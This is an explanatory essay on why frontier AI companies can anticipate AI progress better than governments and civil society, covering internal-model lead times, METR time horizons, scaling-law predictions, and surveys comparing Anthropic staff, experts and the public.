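# Why AI companies foresee AI progress better placed than governments and civil society, and what could narrow the gap

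## What does it mean to anticipate AI progress, and who tries to do it?

AI capability forecasting means estimating what AI systems will be able to do, and by when. A forecast can be narrow, such as the best score on a particular programming test next December, or very broad, such as the year in which machines will do most paid work as well as people. Technology companies rely on these estimates to decide how many chips to buy. Legislatures and ministries need them because laws and school curricula take years to change, and researchers, unions and journalists need them to argue about a technology before it arrives.

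A few companies hold most of the evidence about AI progress because they train the most capable models, test them before anyone else can, and employ many of the people who understand the results. Economists call this an information asymmetry, meaning that one party to a decision knows relevant facts that the others don't. Having more evidence doesn't necessarily mean that these companies foresee the future of AI better than everyone else.

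### Knowing, predicting and being ready

The simplest advantage a company can have is knowledge of its internal models, which its staff can use but which it has not released to the public. When OpenAI released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it described the model as "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself", so some version of it must have been in use inside OpenAI while the public was still using older models. An employee who had watched it work could have told a legislator what the public would learn later, without predicting anything. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use their own models, points to evidence that the time between internal use and public release is sometimes long, and adds that companies may have strong reasons never to release their best future models.

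Anticipating AI progress means making predictions about models that nobody has built yet, and knowing the current models isn't enough to settle those predictions. The fullest recent survey of the field is *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for RAND, an American policy research organisation. Language models drafted most of its text, which the researchers then checked and revised. The researchers observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often disagree widely about what comes next.

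Some of that disagreement comes from predicting different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three moments: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; when products and workplaces widely use it; and when it measurably changes the economy or national security. A computer scientist who expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people) by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. The gaps between these moments vary widely. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into broad productivity gains, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. A company's private information gives it the greatest advantage in seeing the first moment. Effects on employment or productivity are largely public,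 and a statistics office may be better placed than an AI laboratory to observe them.

Being ready to act is also different from forecasting well. A minister who hears that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening learns little about whether any policy would change that chance. Sarma and colleagues compare the problem with defence planning, where officials prepare for plausible and serious contingencies without first agreeing on how probable they are. By that standard, a government could be well prepared despite mediocre forecasts, and the rest of society could have no plan even if a company forecasts superbly. Beliefs about timing still affect plans, however. In policy exercises in 2024, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

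### The companies, the state and civil society

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. They are the only group that routinely sees internal models.

Political actors are the legislatures, ministries and regulators that can make rules for those companies. They have unique legal powers, but for facts about unreleased models they depend largely on what the companies choose or are required to disclose. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts this with medicine, where a pharmaceutical company must give the US Food and Drug Administration detailed trial protocols and results before and during testing. The regulator therefore has information about a drug when its risks are least understood. Governments generally have no such information about AI that a company uses only internally.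 *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, and notes that developers increasingly rely on internally deployed models for AI research itself.

Civil society covers universities, non-profits, unions, the press and citizens. Its members mostly work with models that are already on sale. They cannot compel anyone, and their influence depends on public argument, which is one reason it matters when they learn something.

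Several organisations don't fit into any of these groups. METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a non-profit that studies the most advanced AI agents. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It also receives money from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, and has a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier developers' employees, though it uses significant free access to the companies' models. According to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research, another evaluator, generally asks the parties it works for to pay a market rate, but refuses work where payment depends on the result and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off evaluations of that company.

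Former company staff are common in this middle ground. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI, and worked with DeepMind's chief scientist on forecasting progress in deep learning, according to METR's biography of her. Daniel Kokotajlo, executive director of the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, used to work on scenario planning at OpenAI.

Critics think the middle ground leans towards the companies. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a research centre which also hosts laboratory staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, makes a similar complaint about the members of the AI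 Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, and traces their links to the industry through donors as well as personnel. These ties don't show that any particular finding is wrong, and people who have worked at a frontier developer probably know better which records to ask for. But well-informed outsiders often have close ties to the industry. Their access also comes with conditions. When METR studied Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

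### What there is to measure

The standard measure of AI progress is the benchmark, a fixed set of graded tasks used to compare models. A well-known one, Massive Multitask Language Understanding, is a multiple-choice exam across many academic and professional subjects. GPT-3 scored about 44 percent on it in 2020. By 2024 several models had passed 86 percent, close to the roughly 90 percent that human experts reach, and the test could no longer distinguish between strong models. This makes benchmarks hard to use for forecasting. The online essay *interpreting the metr time horizons post* points out that nobody can predict how the models of 2035 will score on a test that would challenge them, because that test doesn't exist yet.

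METR proposed a way round this in March 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks and records how long they take; for the others it relies on estimates or on times from test runs. It then has the model attempt each task six times and fits a curve to the successes and failures. In its simplest form the curve is

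P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50 percent time horizon, and b is a positive number that sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time horizon measures how hard tasks are by how long they would take a person, and the model itself usually finishes them several times faster. It is based on the time a newcomer would need, such as a freelance contractor, and somebody who already knew the project would need less.

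In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks that long. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure on 20 November. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) relays the main figures: recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, a task that depends on judgement, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

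Equal multiples on this scale also don't represent equal increases in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

METR's public chart covers only released models. An evaluation takes at least a week or two, and some models never get one, so the chart lags behind the models companies have in-house. Internal data can also show weaker performance than outsiders assume. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times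 Google's. Some of that gap is expected because METR's tasks are tidier than real research. Only the companies could have supplied the internal figures, but these describe the present and don't show who would have predicted next year's figures correctly.

### How people make forecasts

Sarma and colleagues review most of the methods in use:

- Expert surveys ask AI researchers when they expect some milestone. The wording matters enormously. In a large 2023 survey the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116.
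- Crowd forecasts combine the estimates of many people, through scoring rules or betting markets. On the platform Metaculus the median date for AGI moved from about 2070, as of 2020, to about 2033 in early 2026, though the platform defines AGI less demandingly than many researchers do.
- Trend extrapolation extends a measured line into the future. The line may be a benchmark score, a time horizon or a scaling law, which is a fitted curve relating a model's error to the computing power, data and size used in training.
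- Models based on computing power estimate how much computation a human-level system would need, often by analogy with the brain, and then project when that much will be available. Modest changes to the assumptions about the brain can move the answer by decades.
- Scenarios work through one possible course of events in detail. The best known is *AI 2027*, from the AI Futures Project. AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes a four-hour exercise built on it, in which laboratory researchers, congressional staffers and journalists have taken part.

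Even the most mechanical of these methods requires considerable judgement. In January 2026, for example, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, forecast the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The record was then about five hours, and horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by December. Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours in case the trend had sped up. By early March a newer model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours (95 percent confidence interval 5.3 to 66), and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Horizons grow a little more than threefold in a year if they double every seven months, as they did on average from 2019 to 2025, but tenfold if they double every 3.6 months. A forecaster who starts from a horizon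 of 40 hours, or one working week, would therefore predict about three working weeks a year later or about ten, depending on which past period they think is the better guide.

### Three reasons to listen to a company

In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected powerful AI systems to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. How much weight a legislator should give this forecast depends on what it was based on.

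Anthropic may have known more because it had seen results that nobody outside had. If so, the remedy is to disclose those results, either to the public or in confidence to a regulator. Or its staff may have been better at prediction, through practice or closeness to the work. Publishing the data would then help only partly, because governments and universities would also need skilled forecasters of their own, with track records that others can check. A parliament gains little from receiving internal test results if nobody there can interpret them.

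The remaining possibility is that frontier developers are mostly more vocal about AI progress, rather than better at foreseeing it. Sarma and colleagues point out that the firms investing the most in AI are often the ones predicting the fastest progress, so their spending and their forecasts aren't independent evidence for each other. If that is the main explanation, more company data won't fix the problem, and it would be better to fund forecasters who have no stake in the outcome and listen to them. All three explanations can be partly true of the same company, and the mix may differ between a claim about a model it is already testing and a claim about the economy in 2035.

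## How far apart are the companies and everyone else?

In August 2026 Anthropic asked its own staff and a large sample of Americans mostly the same questions about the future of AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 percent of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of US adults. Besides expectations, another measure of the distance between the companies and everyone else is lead time, the difference in age between the models company staff already use and the older ones outsiders can study.

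### What Anthropic's staff and the American public expect

According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the full report, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 American adults online and weighted their answers to match the adult population. Anthropic ran an internal poll that 1,334 employees from all departments answered, and their answers were not weighted. Both groups judged when AI could match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, ranging from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level discovery. The question covered only technical ability, not whether anyone would use AI for the task.

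The groups largely agreed about what AI could already do but disagreed about what it would be able to do by 2030, most of all in their own jobs. On average, American workers expected AI to be able to do the work that takes up 28 percent of their working hours by then, while Anthropic's staff expected 75 percent. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work, compared with 5 percent of American workers.

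The figures about people's own jobs differ partly because the jobs themselves differ. A nurse and a programmer could have the same view of AI's future and still give very different answers. The Nobel question is a fairer comparison because everyone was judging the same event.

The percentages for Americans, including the 39 percent, exclude people who answered "don't know", who made up 12 to 21 percent of respondents depending on the question. If the Nobel question was typical, only about 31 to 34 percent of all the Americans asked said they expected such a discovery. The staff could skip questions but had no "don't know" option. The American sample also came from people who had signed up for an online panel, so it missed adults who don't use the internet, and weighting may not fully correct for that. When Morning Consult repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in September, the 39 percent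 had risen to 44 percent.

The researchers also ran each person's answers through Anthropic's own economic model. The median American's answers implied that the US economy would grow by 5.4 percent in 2030, about twice its usual rate, and the median employee's implied 17.1 percent. At those rates, the economy would double in about 13 years and in less than four and a half years, respectively. Respondents didn't predict these growth rates themselves, and a different model would produce different ones. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* places the typical American's answers close to a scenario of "substantial change", with GDP 10 percent higher by 2030 than it would be without AI. The American public therefore expects rapid change, though far less than Anthropic's staff do.

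### Why the staff might expect more

Sacher and colleagues think the difference comes mainly from experience. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong, so the groups seem to have similar theories of how the labour market works. They differ in how useful they find AI now. Among Americans who use AI at work, 26 percent said it cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 59 percent of the staff. According to Park, beliefs about time savings account for more of the difference in implied growth than any other factor.

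Anthropic's staff work in unusual conditions. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August AI agents were working six hours interactively for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Someone who works like this every day might reasonably expect other workplaces to follow. Anthropic's *Economics* page lists another article with the same idea in its title, *Working at the frontier shapes expectations for the future*.

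There are other explanations, though. For example, people who already expect AI to transform the world are more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic, so the expectations may have come before the experience. Researchers can't separate these explanations with a single survey. They would need to ask people about their expectations before they joined and again a year or two later. Wilmers and colleagues did follow the same employees over time, but to study their output, which rose as they adopted new AI tools, rather than their expectations.

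The other explanation is that employees who own shares have a financial reason to believe in Anthropic's technology. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the company is now public and worth about $1 trillion. This doesn't prove that they are biased. However, the 91 percent describes only the people who chose to answer at one company, and staff at OpenAI or Google DeepMind might have answered differently. Anthropic also stated that the answers don't represent its plans or official forecasts.

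### Forecasters and researchers outside Anthropic

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys a much wider group. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year project that collects forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The superforecasters have a proven record of accurate probability forecasts in tournaments, mostly about geopolitics. The experts take the task seriously, spending a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). They include industry leaders as well as outsiders such as academics, economists and policy researchers.

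The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports when its panel expected AGI to arrive, based on forecasts made between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Its definition of AGI is demanding. The system must be commercially available, outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90 percent of that occupation's useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance of it by 2039. Superforecasters gave the same 80 percent and a median date of 2047.

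It would be easy to report this as "experts expect AGI in 2050", but the date assumes that AGI arrives this century. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

and the chance by 2039 is about 20 percent. The date by which AGI becomes more likely than not moves to the late 2050s. This is only approximate, because it combines the median answers to two separate questions.

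It would also be wrong to subtract 2030 from 2050 and conclude that Anthropic's staff are 20 years ahead of the experts. An AI system could make a Nobel-level discovery in chemistry and still be worse than a good lawyer or accountant. The LEAP definition requires success in every occupation, a commercial product and a limited price, and each of these requirements can only push the date back. The main surveys ask about quite different events:

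| Who answered | When | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff | August 2026 | AI can make a Nobel-level discovery | 91% expect it by 2030 |
| US adults | August 2026 | The same | 39% expect it by 2030 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, as the panel defines it | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | Median 2047 |
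| AI researchers | 2023 | Full automation of labour | Median 2116 |

The researchers and the superforecasters both predicted 2047, but this is a coincidence. The researchers were considering every task, including physical ones, and gave their answer three years before the superforecasters did.

LEAP's own questions have caused confusion too. One early question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would eventually choose each description as the best match. An answer of 20 percent for rapid progress means the forecaster expects 20 percent of panelists to choose that description, not that rapid progress has a 20 percent chance of happening. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after critics pointed this out.

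For a more useful comparison, LEAP asked all three of its groups to forecast METR's 80 percent time horizon, which is shorter than the 50 percent one. The groups nearly agreed about the end of 2026, with experts predicting 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. But their median estimates for when a model would reach eight hours were 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. This looks like the pattern in Anthropic's survey, where people agreed about the present but disagreed more the further ahead they looked.

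Opinions outside the companies are also changing. LEAP asks its panel to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where level 7 is the most important technology of a decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is the most important of a century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both in mid-2025 and nine months later, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's only from 7.18 to 7.25. On this question, at least, the superforecasters are now close to the experts, and the public is further behind both than it was.

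Surveys of attitudes toward AI can't substitute for surveys about when people expect it to advance, since someone may think AI will be enormously powerful by 2030 and dread it. In the 2026 survey, 57.5 percent of experts and 42 percent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Wiblin's interview with Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center, which has surveyed both groups, describes a similar division, with the public much more worried.

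### How old is the evidence that outsiders see?

Lead time is harder to measure than opinion because companies rarely publish the date their staff begin using a model. GPT-4 is a partial exception. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, about seven months later. This is only one example, from a period when companies released new models less often.

Release dates give a rough idea of the companies' lead over the public in 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) lists release dates 84 days apart for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. If staff use each new model for between a third of that interval and all of it before its release, they are about one to three months ahead of the public. This is a guess based on the release schedule, and the lead would be longer for any model a company held back.

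LEAP's time-horizon question shows how a lead like this can matter. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80 percent time horizon that METR had published was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, already close to what the panel expected for the end of the year. Anthropic's staff were presumably working with Mythos before METR published the result, so they could have answered the question partly from observation, while most of the panel had to predict.

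Some outsiders are further behind because they need open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, so a university researcher can examine a model's internal workings, retrain it freely and keep a copy even if the developer withdraws it. The researcher can test a closed model through the company's website or paid interface, but usually can't do any of these things.

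Raschka measured how far each open-weight model was behind by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures grow by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag has not shrunk steadily over the years. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025.

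The answer also depends on the test. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag of open-weight models since January 2026 at four months on its own index. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months where the test questions are public, but 8 to 10 months where they are private. A likely reason is that developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, which would make their models look stronger than they are. If so, the private tests measure the lag more accurately.

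These figures all compare open-weight models with publicly available closed models. Raschka points out that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A researcher who depends on downloadable models is therefore behind the companies by the published lag plus any time the companies had those capabilities before release.

### What a few months are worth

A delay of a few months matters more when progress is fast. Suppose that time horizons double every D months and that the newest model an observer can see is L months behind the best one in use inside a company. If the observer takes the older model as the current state of AI, they understate the true time horizon by a factor of

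2^(L/D)

The table compares METR's latest doubling time, about 3.6 months, with the older average of seven.

| How far behind the observer is | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 4 months | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 7 months | 3.8 | 2.0 |

A doubling time of 3.5 months, which was a common estimate earlier in 2026, gives almost the same results: 1.5, 2.2 and 4.

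Suppose the best public model can do tasks that take a person a 40-hour working week. A company's internal model that is two months ahead could do tasks that take about 59 hours, and one seven months ahead could do tasks that take about 154 hours, or nearly four working weeks. Amazon Ergo's lag of 177 days corresponds to a factor of about 3 in time horizon, and adding two months of internal lead raises this to about 4.5. That calculation assumes that a lag on Raschka's index is also a lag in time horizon, which may not be true.

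The gap is smaller than these factors suggest. A time horizon four times as long doesn't mean a model is four times as capable, and the measurements are very uncertain. The model that led Cotra to revise the January forecast had an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, but the top of the confidence interval was more than 12 times the bottom. An outsider who had seen the internal model would still have been unsure of its time horizon.

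An outsider can also correct for the delay. Someone who knows that their evidence is four months old and that horizons double every 3.6 months can multiply the reported horizon by 2.2. The correction fails when the pace changes and the outsider hasn't noticed. If they still believed in the old seven-month doubling, they would multiply by only 1.5 and get a figure about a third too low. Early access is therefore most valuable around a change of pace, when company staff can see that the old trend no longer holds and everyone else is still extending it.

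None of this shows who forecasts better. Anthropic's 1,334 respondents use the same tools and talk to one another, so they could easily share a mistake, and nobody can check their answers about 2030 yet. The study also compares what the two groups expected AI to be able to do on the eight tasks by 2027, and those forecasts can be checked sooner.

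## What do AI companies know that lets them forecast?

A company about to train a large model already has a lot of evidence about how the model will turn out. This includes the results of small test runs, models still in training, unpublished methods, and records of how the company's staff use AI. Some of this evidence supports precise predictions months ahead, and some is closer to a subjective impression expressed as a number.

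### Predicting a large model from small ones

Language models begin with pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. The error at this stage, known as the loss, is higher when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. Loss tends to fall along a smooth curve as a developer spends more computing power on training. One common form of this scaling law is

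L(C) = E + aC^(-b)

Here C is the amount of computing power and L(C) is the loss of the resulting model. E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of computing power would remove, because nobody could predict every next word people write. The constant a is the avoidable loss when C equals 1, and b sets how quickly the avoidable loss shrinks as C grows.

To take an invented example, suppose a company trains three small models with 1, 10 and 100 units of computing power and measures losses of 2.70, 2.59 and 2.49. Before rounding, the first tenfold increase lowered the loss by 0.109 and the next by 0.097. From the rate at which these gains shrink, the company can work out that E is 1.7, a is 1 and b is 0.05. With 10,000 units it should therefore expect

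L(10,000) = 1.7 + 10,000^(-0.05) = 1.7 + 0.63 = 2.33

The small runs used 111 units in total, about 1 percent of what the large one needs, so the company can find out at little cost whether the large run is worth paying for. If the loss later comes out at 2.45, its engineers will know that something went wrong. They would want more than three small runs, because a curve with three unknown constants will pass through almost any three points, which makes a good fit weak evidence that the curve is right.

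Anyone can do this arithmetic, but the constants depend on the recipe, meaning the mixture of text, the design of the network and the training settings. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys published scaling laws and finds that b is about 0.05 in nearly all the studies that leave out E, whereas a fit that includes E gives about 0.154. Even an outsider who knew that E was 1.7 and a was 1, but took b = 0.154 from the literature, would predict a loss of 1.94 for the large model, which is off by 0.39, nearly twice the whole improvement across the three small runs. A university could train small models, but it would learn the constants for its own recipe, not OpenAI's. It also wouldn't know how much computing power OpenAI planned to use.

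### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

The classic demonstration is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Engineers fitted a curve of this kind to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without looking at any partial results, they very accurately predicted the model's final loss on internal OpenAI code that was not in the training data.

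They also tried to predict an ability. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems in Python. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It then extrapolated from models that had used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, using the relationship

−average of log(pass rate) = αC^(-k)

where α and k are positive constants. The left side is zero for a model that passes every problem on every try, and it grows as successes become rarer. OpenAI showed the result for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. The other five were almost as good, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

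OpenAI could apply this method only to problems that even the small models occasionally solved, because the logarithm of a zero success rate is undefined. It could forecast how quickly a weak ability would become strong, but not the arrival of an ability that the small models lacked entirely. Some trends also reversed. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones. GPT-4 did well on it, so extending the trend would have given a forecast in the wrong direction.

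OpenAI registered the HumanEval predictions before training finished but published them together with the results, so outsiders could not compare them with their own forecasts beforehand. Outsiders also could not repeat the calculation, because OpenAI, citing competition and safety, withheld the model's architecture, including its size, along with the hardware, the amount of computing power, the training method and how it built the dataset. The charts give computing power only as a fraction of GPT-4's. OpenAI wrote that it planned to register predictions for a range of abilities before future large runs, and hoped that other developers would do the same.

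### Why a lower loss doesn't translate directly into abilities

Loss is an average over a vast amount of text, so it doesn't directly show what a legislator wants to know, such as whether a model can find security flaws or do an accountant's job. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that loss predicts how well models do on tests, but that on some tasks they only start to improve once the loss falls below a threshold. Suppose the threshold for some task in the invented example is 2.4. All three small models would be guessing, and so would a model with 1,000 units of computing power, whose loss would be 2.41. The model with 10,000 units would be past the threshold, but no one could have predicted this from the small models' scores on that task. A company that has trained many large models may know where such thresholds lie for familiar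 tasks, but it can't know them for tasks that no model has yet managed.

A further complication is that pretraining is only the first stage. Companies then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for behaviour such as solving a science problem or writing code that works. Loss measures none of this, as Anthropic's chief science officer points out: Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit on AI development. The Japanese news site oaoage reproduces some of the figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). For four OpenAI models they are:

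| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Someone who knew only the models' losses would have ranked GPT-4.5 first and seen no difference between GPT-4o and o1. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

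A company can still tell from loss that the pace of progress has changed. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since February, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI's staff probably couldn't have been sure of this in February, since one unusually good model isn't enough to establish a trend. But they could follow the trend as they trained each new model, while the public saw it only in November. Since loss doesn't directly measure ability, this doesn't mean that models are improving seven times as fast at useful work.

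### Models in training and unpublished methods

Kaplan responded to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, and noted that companies rarely share such data. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, the charts include three internal models from August, September and November that Anthropic had still not released in early December. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. By early December, the August model had gone unreleased for more than three months, longer than the one-to-three-month lead that the release schedule alone would suggest.

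A company also learns a good deal about a model before finishing it. Its staff can compare the loss with the predicted curve when pretraining ends, and test partly trained versions during reinforcement learning. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that on 7 August, while OpenAI was still running reinforcement learning on its Astra models, preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might have reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's safety rules. OpenAI immediately moved the model into more secure research environments, and described the episode publicly a month later. Companies also know about their disappointing training runs, which outsiders seldom hear about.

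New methods change the scaling law itself. Suppose the company in the invented example discovers a technique that makes each unit of computing power as effective as ten. Its large run would then reach a loss of about 2.26 instead of 2.33. The company could update its forecast as soon as a small run confirmed the discovery, while an outsider counting chips would still predict 2.33.

Outsiders do seem to make this mistake. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote in December 2026 that people tend to overestimate how much computing power the company's models need. According to 机器之心, most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, used fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations in a single training run, and many used far fewer. If people inferred larger runs from the models' abilities, they probably credited chips with progress that came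 from better methods.

Informing the public conflicts with keeping commercial secrets, because a fact that would improve an outsider's forecast may also help a competitor catch up. Anthropic said the redactions in METR's assessment were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

### Private tests, chips and usage

OpenAI measures loss on code that serves as a private benchmark, with the usual advantage that models haven't trained on it. But nobody else can check the results or compare them directly with another company's. As oaoage explains, Anthropic measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare only the slopes of the two companies' curves, not the numbers themselves. Developers can also shift the numbers by changing how they set up training or format the test.

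A company knows the value of C, the computing power in the scaling law, from its plans for chips. It knows what it has ordered, when the chips should arrive, and how it plans to divide them among training, experiments and serving customers. Outsiders can see part of this. Sarma and colleagues count trends in computing power and investment among the inputs with genuine predictive value, because hardware costs follow known patterns and investors are risking their own money.

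The totals can hide the most important changes, though. In the week after OpenAI restricted its Astra models, the computing power it gave to reinforcement learning on them fell by a further 59.2 percent. Researchers moved most of it to other models, whose computing power rose by 17.2 percent. This offset about 85 percent of the loss, which implies that the total fell by only about 2 percent. An observer who could measure only the data centres' electricity use would have seen almost no change, even though work on the strongest model had dropped by more than half.

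Companies also see how people use their models. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the median user in the company's research department generated 56 times more text with AI in June 2026 than in November 2025. The figure was 32 times more in customer support, 27 times more in engineering and 13 times more in the legal team. OpenAI could see lawyers taking up a tool designed for programmers well before any national survey of work showed it.

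This is better evidence about how quickly people will adopt AI than about what the next model will be able to do. An agent also generates more text when it wastes effort. Smaller signs may be more revealing. For example, fewer researchers came to the office hours where several OpenAI teams helped with failing experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

### How much of the research AI does

If AI speeds up AI research, past trends will understate future progress, because the researchers who produced those trends had less help from AI. Sarma and colleagues consider this speedup the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains in capability. OpenAI and Anthropic began publishing figures on it in 2026.

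OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often AI agents finish, without human help, the tasks researchers give them. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The rate also depended heavily on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

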